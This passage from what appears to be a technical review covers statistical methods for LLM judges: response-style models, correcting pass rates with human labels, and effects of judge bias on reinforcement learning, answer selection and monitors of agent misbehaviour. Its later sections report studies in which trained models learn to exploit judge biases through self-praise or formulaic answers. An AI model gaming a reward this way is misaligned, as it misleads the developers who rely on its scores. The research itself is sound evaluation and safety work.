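The 2023 simulation helps reconcile these findings. It compared two groups with the same average trait, one of which had a more extreme response style by one standard deviation. Most answers fell in the lower half of a four-point scale, so the more extreme group gave more 1s and appeared to have less of the trait. The table shows the error in the estimated difference between the groups, in standard deviations, for a ten-question test.

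| Model that produced the answers | No style term fitted | Response tree fitted | Added dimension fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added dimension | −0.51 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Response tree | −0.34 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

Fitting the wrong style model was better than fitting none, but it corrected too little in one case and too much in the other. When the two groups had the same average style, the error was close to zero whichever model the researchers fitted, although individual scores could still be wrong.

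The choice of model can also change the conclusion in real data. Students in Malaysia reported a weaker work ethic in mathematics than students in Costa Rica. The gap was 0.36 standard deviations in a model without a style term and 0.15 in a response tree model. With an added dimension, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The tree fitted best, but there is no independent measure of work ethic to show which estimate is right.

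*Using IRTree Models to Promote Selection Validity* simulated hiring decisions and found that ignoring a real extreme style led to poor selection, while correcting for an absent one did very little harm. Merhof and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who wants to interpret the style values themselves.

Evaluators can easily create the worst case by accident if they have one judge score chatbot A and a judge with a more extreme response style score chatbot B. The comparison is then between two groups with different styles, and the error could be as large as those in the table.

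### What changes for LLM judges

Response style is a property of the judge rather than of the work being scored, which limits what correcting for it can do. In the model with added dimensions and equal discrimination for every criterion, two works with the same total score from the same judge get the same quality estimate, whatever the judge's style. Correcting a single judge's scores therefore changes their spacing but not the ranking of the works. The correction is useful for comparing work scored by different judges or for applying a pass mark.

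The amount of data is also very different. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) collected more than 8.9 million ratings from language models. If a judge gives an end point 30 percent of the time, 10,000 ratings of different works measure that rate with a standard error of under half a percentage point. Rating ten works a thousand times each also produces 10,000 ratings, but they measure the judge's habits only on those ten works.

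With this much data, a developer can estimate all four thresholds of a five-point scale directly for each judge, without assuming that the judge's habits fit an extreme or midpoint style. This would also capture a tendency to overuse one particular score.

Even a precise estimate of extreme style needs a reference point. A judge that gives many 1s and 5s may have an extreme style, or it may have received very bad and very good work. Comparing its scores with other judges' scores for the same work shows only how their styles differ. In the equation for added dimensions, adding 1 to every judge's extreme style and subtracting 1 from dₖ for both end points leaves every prediction unchanged. Schoenmakers and colleagues (2026) write that extreme responding has no natural neutral point and that analysts can detect it only if respondents differ. If every judge in a panel avoids the end points equally,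 the model's estimates will show no style. Using human raters as the zero point, as with severity, would reveal the shared habit.

Estimating how response styles vary across judges is harder than estimating the style of any single judge. Survey models assume that respondents' styles come from a common distribution, and they pull each person's noisy estimate towards the average. With 12 independent judges, the estimated spread of that distribution would be uncertain by roughly 21 percent. If the 12 are really variants of four underlying models, the uncertainty is about 41 percent. Debelak and colleagues' method for finding subgroups that weigh trait and style differently kept at least 300 respondents in each subgroup. At that minimum, even two subgroups would require 600 independent language models, more than exist.

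Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating a population of raters from a small panel, such as five people, and recommend treating each rater's values separately. The same advice suits LLM judges, because a developer can learn one judge's style very well from its scores but can infer little from them about another model's style.

### Rater models that include style

Some models for human raters already combine severity with style. Mignemi and colleagues describe earlier extensions of the many-facet model that capture response style but assume that all raters are equally consistent. Their own model drops that assumption. In simplified form, and in the notation of the many-facet model, it is:

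log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = aⱼ(qₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − ωⱼₖ)

Here aⱼ is the judge's discrimination, as in the graded response model, and the new term ωⱼₖ is judge j's adjustment to threshold k. If each judge's adjustments add up to zero, αⱼ still measures severity, and the pattern of the adjustments measures style.

Sharp discrimination and an extreme style both produce many 5s for good work, so the two could be confused in a model with a term for only one of them. They have opposite effects on middling work. The table uses thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

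| Judge | End points given to middling work (q = 0) | 5s given to good work (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a = 1, no style) | 11% | 57% |
| Sharp (a = 2, no style) | 2% | 72% |
| Extreme (a = 1, extreme style of 1) | 25% | 78% |

A test set therefore needs plenty of middling work as well as clear successes and failures.

### The missing experiment for judges

No published study appears to have fitted a response tree or an added style dimension to LLM judges. Cong and colleagues describe earlier research that applied many-facet and graded response models to these judges, mainly to assess severity, consistency and agreement with people. Choi and colleagues come closest, estimating separate thresholds for each version of a prompt. They warn against comparing thresholds between judges that skip some scores. On a five-point scale, a judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 has two thresholds, while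 a judge that uses all five scores has four.

One of their results may reflect judges avoiding the end points of the scale. They measured the gap in estimated quality between the work a judge gave its highest score and the work it gave its lowest, and divided it by the same gap for human raters. The ratio was above 1 in nearly every case, and reached 4.4 for the visual quality of edited images. A judge that gives its top and bottom scores only to exceptionally good or bad work would produce a wide gap, but the evidence is only suggestive because more precise quality estimates for the judges than for the human raters would do the same.

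Zhang and colleagues name correcting the scores afterwards as a natural next step for the judges that compressed their clock-drawing scores. A test of style models for that purpose could work as follows:

1. Choose about a dozen judges from as many developers as possible, and at least two trained people who score independently.
2. Have all of them score several hundred works from unrelated tasks, such as drawings, essays and customer-service replies, with similar numbers at each quality level.
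3. Word each criterion in both directions, and repeat a sample of the calls to measure random variation.
4. Fit four models to half of the tasks: severity alone, a threshold set for each judge, added style dimensions, and a response tree in which quality affects every decision.
5. Use the estimates to correct the scores on the other tasks, and compare the results with human scores that played no part in the fitting.

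The comparison should include a linear conversion based on a few anchors, since that already corrects simple stretching and compression. A style model would be worth its extra complexity only if it outperformed the conversion on held-out tasks.

This correction could easily fail. In rating-scale tests by Jo and colleagues, the task explained much more of the instability in scores than the choice of model. If a judge avoids the end points for clock drawings but not for essays, a single style value for that judge will correct the scores on one task and distort them on the other. The developer would then have to estimate separate thresholds for each task.

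## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human labels

Methods that rely only on the judges' own answers, such as many-facet Rasch models, will miss an error that every judge makes. Suppose a panel agrees on every verdict and passes 93 percent of a batch of comments on student programs. Perhaps 93 percent of the comments are good and the judges made no mistakes, or perhaps only 86 percent are good and every judge passed the same three quarters of the bad ones. The verdicts look the same either way. A person who checks 100 comments at random can tell which is true, because in the second case about 11 of them will be bad comments that the judges passed.

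Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together when choosing the better of two answers. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and tested them on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.206. If the errors of n judges correlate at ρ, the panel contains as much independent evidence as this number of unrelated judges:

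n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These ten judges are therefore equivalent to 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Calculating these correlations requires trusted labels, because without them a shared mistake looks the same as agreement on the right answer. Switching to another kind of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the errors of decision models and LLM judges stayed correlated even with each vendor's higher-tier models.

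Judges can also share a standard that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.36 between two judges, 0.36 between two people, and 0.21 between a judge and a person. On task quality, which had verifiable requirements, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, compared with 0.47 between two people. Averaging more judges moved the result towards the judges' shared standard rather than the human one.

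### Stable scores and correct scores

Repeating a call and averaging the scores reduces random variation but not errors the judge makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question and found diminishing returns in stability after about 20.

In Sunkavalli's essay audit, 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeated calls came from the temperature setting. Setting the temperature to zero made the judges more repeatable but changed their severity only slightly, by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

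Reliability statistics from a single round of verdicts can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and therefore knew every correct verdict. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have received almost the same figure as Haiku, so a KR-20 of 0.52 is not evidence here that the judge is unreliable.

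KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7 percent, it ranged from 0.01 for a uniform set of answers to 0.68 for a varied one. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues treating a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the ability to judge.

Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. It showed that Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the checklist points that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1 percent of those the answer contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

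### Correcting a pass rate

Error rates like these can correct the share of work that a judge passes. Let θ be the true share of good work. The judge passes good work at its true positive rate (TPR) and bad work at 1 minus its true negative rate (TNR):

observed rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

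corrected rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 93 percent of comments. Its true positive rate is 96 percent and its true negative rate is 25 percent, which are typical of the programming study by Jain and colleagues. The corrected estimate of the share of good comments is (0.93 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.21 = 0.857. As a check, 1,000 comments would include 857 good ones, of which the judge passes 823, and 143 bad ones, of which it passes 107, for a total of 930 passes, or 93 percent.

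Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies errors, so a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by almost five points. The true positive rate matters nearly as much: lowering it from 96 to 95 percent would raise the corrected rate to 90 percent. A one-point error in the true negative rate moves the corrected rate by only 0.7 points, because so few comments are bad. An observed rate of 97 percent would give an impossible corrected rate of 105 percent, so at least one of the three inputs would have to be wrong.

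The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

### Uncertainty from the labelled sample

The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of their corrected rate is:

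[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate on n items, and the labelled sample contains m₀ bad items and m₁ good ones. Suppose the judge has assessed 1,000 comments and experts have labelled a random sample of 200 others, about 171 of them good and 29 bad. The 95 percent interval is 85.7 ± 7.5 points using only the first term in the brackets, but widens to ± 18 points using all three.

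In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

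The experts' 200 labels alone would give a narrower interval, ± 4.9 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85 percent, even with unlimited judged items. If both are 90 percent, the judge helps only when the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

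### Prediction-powered inference

The pass-rate correction uses the labelled sample only to estimate error rates and ignores the share of good work in it. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses that information too:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

For example, a judge might pass 93 percent of all comments. On the labelled sample, it passes 94 percent and the experts pass 87 percent, which is 7 points lower. The corrected estimate for all comments is then 93 − 7 = 86 percent. The same formula works for scores on a scale.

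A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average and adds a weighted adjustment:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the original formula. PPI++ estimates the weight from the data, so a judge whose scores correlate weakly with human labels gets a weight near zero. The table compares the methods for the judge above, using the same 1,000 judged comments and 200 labelled ones.

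| Method | 95 percent margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | ± 18 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.4 |
| Human labels alone | ± 4.9 |
| PPI++ | ± 4.7 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order on Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with human votes for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the pass-rate correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so these judges saved no human work.

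Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that a judge is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labelled items, N is the total number of items, and r is the correlation between judge and human scores. For the judge in the table, r² is only 0.08, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 215 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is about as informative as one and a half without the judge, and advises against using the judge if r² is below 0.2. There may also be a limit to how much correction can help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the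 model it evaluates.

### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often check a judge against a few human ratings and, if agreement is high, run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with groups that had no true difference, so a sound test should have produced false findings only 5 percent of the time. On five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and they fell to the expected level only when agreement was above 0.99. On yes/no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but tests on the scores of one simulated judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37 percent of the time.

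High agreement with human labels can make a judge more misleading, because when scores have less random error, a small bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant false difference. Suppose a judge overrates one of two equally good chatbots by 0.1 points and scores 1,000 answers from each. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the false gap is 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant. A less noisy judge with a standard deviation of 0.7 would agree better with people, but the same false gap would be 3.2 standard errors.

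Arawjo also found a real example in 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score of six judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores on 30 essays per topic, a level conventionally called "substantial" agreement. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47), and neither did the judges' scores after a prediction-powered correction (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of human labels, the difference was significant in 5 percent of them.

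Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies these corrections automatically. It requires at least 15 human labels for each system under comparison, and Arawjo recommends 30.

### When error rates differ between systems

A developer might estimate a judge's error rates on one chatbot and apply them to another to save labelling. Suppose 85.7 percent of each chatbot's answers are good, but the judge rejects 25 percent of A's bad answers and 35 percent of B's. Overall, it passes 93.0 percent of A's answers and 91.6 percent of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 85.7 percent for A and 78.9 percent for B, which widens the false gap from 1.4 points to 6.8.

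Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points worse in the raw verdicts and 33 points worse after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. The 95 percent interval for the corrected gap ran from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favour. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

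Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its confidence interval did not include the true gap. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

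A preference for long answers could easily cause unequal error rates. In an example with simulated data, Arawjo compared ordinary feedback with shorter, plainer feedback. The judge rewarded length and scored the plain version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version put the plain version 1.43 points ahead, close to its true advantage of 1.5. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

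### Choosing the sample and checking the labels

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to be drawn at random from the items under evaluation. For example, a judge that passes 96 percent of good comments and fails 25 percent of bad ones would pass 93 percent of a set in which 85.7 percent are good. If a developer deliberately built a labelled sample in which half the comments were bad, the judge would pass 85.5 percent of the sample and the experts 50 percent. Subtracting that 35.5-point difference from 93 percent would give an estimate of 57.5 percent, far below the true 85.7 percent.

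The pass-rate correction would still give the right answer, because it doesn't depend on the share of good work in the sample. Lee and colleagues emphasise this as its main advantage. But the bad comments in the sample must be as hard to detect as those in the full set, or the estimated true negative rate will be wrong. For both methods, the developer also needs to keep the labelled items separate from any used to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge would probably make fewer errors on items used for that purpose than on new work.

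Both methods treat the human labels as correct. Human raters also have severity and halo effects, and if they are too lenient, the corrected average will be too high. Labels from a public benchmark need checking as well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring methods that did not take account of the quality being judged still reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets.

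### Averages and single scores

Correcting the average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the batch of 1,000 comments, the developer learns that about 143 are bad but not which ones. The comments the judge passed still include 107 bad ones, and 34 of the 70 it rejected are good.

On rating scales, too, the correction changes the totals but not the individual scores. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rated 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and overused the middle. It rated about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250. Correcting the totals with 200 human labels lowered that count to about 265. The method also has to estimate how often the judge mistakes each category for each of the others, which is difficult when some categories are rare.

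Balanced keying, anchors and item response models aim to correct individual scores, and most of their cost comes from extra calls to the judge. They suit decisions about particular pieces of work, such as which answers pass, but each removes only the biases it is designed for. Human labels cost more, especially when each system needs its own sample, but they correct an average even if the developer doesn't know what caused the bias. Anchor essays with human scores share features of both approaches, since they use human labels to shift every score by the same amount.

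The methods can also be combined. If reversed questions and anchors raised the judge's r² with human labels from 0.08 to 0.4, the 200 labels in the programming example would be worth 300 labels instead of 215.

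## What carries over when judges train and monitor AI systems

A survey researcher usually wants an average, such as a country's mean satisfaction with its health service. Developers who use a judge to train or monitor an AI system act on single verdicts, for example to reward an answer, select a draft or flag an action for review. Some biases that badly distort an average are harmless in these uses, while others do serious damage even though they barely affect an average.

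### Rewards that compare answers to one prompt

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned high rewards. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the standard formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

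Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result Aᵢ, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

Suppose a biased judge multiplies every score by a positive number a and adds b. The group's average becomes ar̄ + b and its standard deviation becomes a·s, so the advantage is (arᵢ + b − ar̄ − b) / (a·s), which equals the original Aᵢ. For example, an unbiased judge might score four answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A judge that is one point too lenient gives 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a judge that halves every distance from the midpoint gives 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.5. The advantages are the same in all three cases, so this kind of training needs no correction for constant leniency, acquiescence or compression.

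Some versions of the method, such as *VERPO* (2026), subtract the group's average but do not divide by the standard deviation. Leniency still cancels, but compression doesn't, so the judge that halves the distances between scores also halves the advantages.

The cancellation also requires every answer in the group to get the same shift. If a judge has an agreement style of +0.5, its ratings are half a point too high for a forward statement and, after recoding, half a point too low for a reversed one. A developer who used the forward statement for some answers and the reversed one for others would create a one-point gap between equally good answers. Balanced keying in training therefore means having the judge rate every answer on both statements, or at least rate the whole group on the same one.

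The formula can't recover differences between answers that are lost when a judge rounds scores or reaches the end of the scale. A lenient judge may give a 5 both to an answer that deserves a 4 and to one that deserves a 5. If every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

In the study of medical and scientific answers mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings. Small models trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts. For training, separating similar answers may be worth some loss of accuracy.

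### Severity in yes/no rewards

When the reward is a yes/no verdict, a judge's severity doesn't simply cancel, because it sets the threshold for which answers pass. Rad and colleagues show that if a judge's error rates are constant, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J / s, where J is Youden's J from the pass-rate correction and s is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative.

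A judge that passes 96 percent of good answers and rejects 25 percent of bad ones has a J of 0.21. If half the answers are good, s is 0.35 and the gap is 0.60. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, J would be 0.42 and the gap 0.84. A perfect judge would have a gap of 2. In this model, leniency slows learning without changing its direction. Rad and colleagues also added random errors to the rewards while training a model to write Python programs, and learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

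*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance of random errors. When the rates of false passes and false rejections both rose from 5 to 30 percent, the trained model's best score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869. However, the best score was still 0.781 when both rates were 50 percent, making the verdicts uninformative. The rise from 5 to 30 percent therefore removed about a fifth of the improvement over training with uninformative verdicts.

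*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a verifier's errors were correlated across answers to the same prompt, especially when the correct answer was complex. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a prompt because of its form, every answer in the group gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A judge's severity also matters when one option has a fixed reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A lenient judge raises the average reward for answering but not for abstaining, so its leniency doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained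 with a lenient judge, compared with 11 when trained with an answer key.

### Biases that the trained model learns

The cancellation fails completely when a bias depends on the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as:

score = true quality + B(y) + noise

B(y) is a bias that depends on the answer itself, y. Suppose four answers all deserve a 3, but the judge adds a point to the two that contain self-praise. The scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. A bonus of only 0.1 points would produce the same advantages. The division that removes compression also magnifies a small bias when the answers are otherwise equal.

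Wang and colleagues tested how a biased judge affects training by adding known biases to one. A second judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature. They used four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each bias. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus fell or stopped rising. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

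The model began to exploit the biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when answers with the feature tended to be good early in training, because the ordinary reward then made the feature more common. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced the feature in the two settings where it learned nothing. A bias can therefore remain harmless for a long time before it becomes a problem in training.

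Training differs fundamentally from a survey because the model, in effect, answers repeatedly and learns which answers the judge rewards. People don't take a questionnaire thousands of times to learn this, and an essay doesn't change while someone is grading it. Anchors and human labels from the start of training may therefore miss the errors that matter later, when the model's answers have moved towards whatever the judge overrates.

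*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same test answers kept rising, to 72 percent. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. Claude's errors may have changed as the answers changed, but the trained model's answers also became more formulaic, which suggests that it was exploiting the rubric.

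Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same criteria for every answer in a group, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. Omitting about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on the medical test and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on a science test. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy, so this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

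### Which judge errors reach new questions

Yue and Vance found that when a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question, and only 9 percent of the effect carried over to other questions. Preferences about form did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

Judge errors carried over most strongly when they affected a whole category of question. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98 percent of the other former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94 percent of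 the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's decisions and changed only those 12. The refusal rate was 5 percent when all 12 answers passed and 90 percent when none did.

The strict judge's high threshold turned modest doubt into rejection. For one question, the judge put the probability that "Rome" was correct at 0.96, but its threshold was above 0.98. Correcting the overall severity would not have been enough, because even with the threshold set to accept as many answers as the answer key did, the model still refused 42 percent of the former-state capitals it had known.

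Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, because strict graders with random errors produced similar figures. Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections by kind of question before training, on answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and then counting refusals by kind of question after training.

They also tried rewarding the answer that most samples from the model before training agreed on. This reward used no judge or labels, and models trained with it scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over six combinations of model and dataset. However, choosing the required level of agreement took a labelled sample, and the method may not suit long answers, where agreement is harder to define.

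### Selecting the best of several answers

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. As in training, adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the choice. Neither does any other conversion that preserves the order of the scores, so anchors and severity corrections can't improve the choice.

A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

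The overall correlation was higher because some prompts lead to better answers than others. About 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. If every answer to an easy prompt scores about 9 and every answer to a hard prompt about 5, a judge can get a high correlation by recognising easy prompts, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

Coarse scoring made the choice harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and 67 percent of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21 to 61 percent. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both figures. In a stricter test that compared all four answers and accounted for cost, comparing pairs did worse than scoring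 each answer separately.

Recalibration had almost no effect on selection, as expected. Across five judges, an order-preserving conversion of their scores raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but lowered the share of the possible improvement captured by only 0.3 percentage points. Landesberg recommends reporting the correlation within prompts, the tie rate and the quality of the selected answers. A judge needed a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to capture half of the possible improvement.

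Results can also differ between kinds of prompt. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), one judge met the study's overall standard on 485 items. On the 154 that tested precise instruction-following, it chose the answer labelled as better only 58 times under a strict prompt. Ties counted as failures, so many of the other 96 results may have been ties rather than wrong choices.

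### Flagging rare cases

A monitor decides whether to flag each case without comparing it to another, so severity matters much more here than in training or selection. In the signal detection formulas from *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, H is now the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and F is the share of good cases that it flags. The monitor's ability to tell bad cases from good ones is d′, and its threshold for flagging is c.

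Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks, of which 100 involve misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. It makes 90 correct flags and 1,998 false alarms, so only 4.3 percent of its flags are correct. The table shows what happens when the threshold changes but d′ stays the same.

| Good cases flagged | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
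|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 37% |
| 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Moving from 2 to 5 percent catches five more bad cases but adds about 3,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many flagged cases the company can review. To catch 90 percent of the bad cases with half of its flags correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09 percent and a d′ of about 4.4. Changing the present monitor's threshold cannot achieve that.

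The figures for other thresholds depend on the formulas' assumption of equal variation. A developer can check that assumption by asking the judge for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each confidence level acts as a separate threshold, so one set of ratings gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds. The developer can then use these rates to choose a threshold.

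If a developer flags a fixed share of cases, such as the most suspicious 2 percent, a constant shift or stretch in the monitor's scores doesn't affect which cases are flagged, because it doesn't change their order. But the number of flags then stays the same even if misbehaviour becomes much more common. A developer who runs some cases with known answers through the monitor can instead use a fixed threshold and adjust it when the scores shift.

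The threshold may also depend on how the work is presented. In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, each added level of detail about the recommender's checks raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44 percent. The effect appeared mostly in the three open-weight models and was barely present in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A developer who sets a threshold using short logs should therefore test it again on long ones. Asking the question in both directions is also worthwhile, because the tool-use study found that a preference for the word "No" can look like caution.

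Human labels are harder to use when bad cases are rare. If about one task in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain too few bad cases to estimate what share the judge catches, so that estimate requires a separate collection of realistic bad cases.

Correcting the overall flag rate wouldn't give a useful estimate of how common misbehaviour is, either. In the example, the monitor flags 2.09 percent of all tasks, and the pass-rate formula correctly returns 0.1 percent. But if the developer overestimated the false-alarm rate by only 0.1 percentage points, the formula would return a negative number.

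### Panels of related judges

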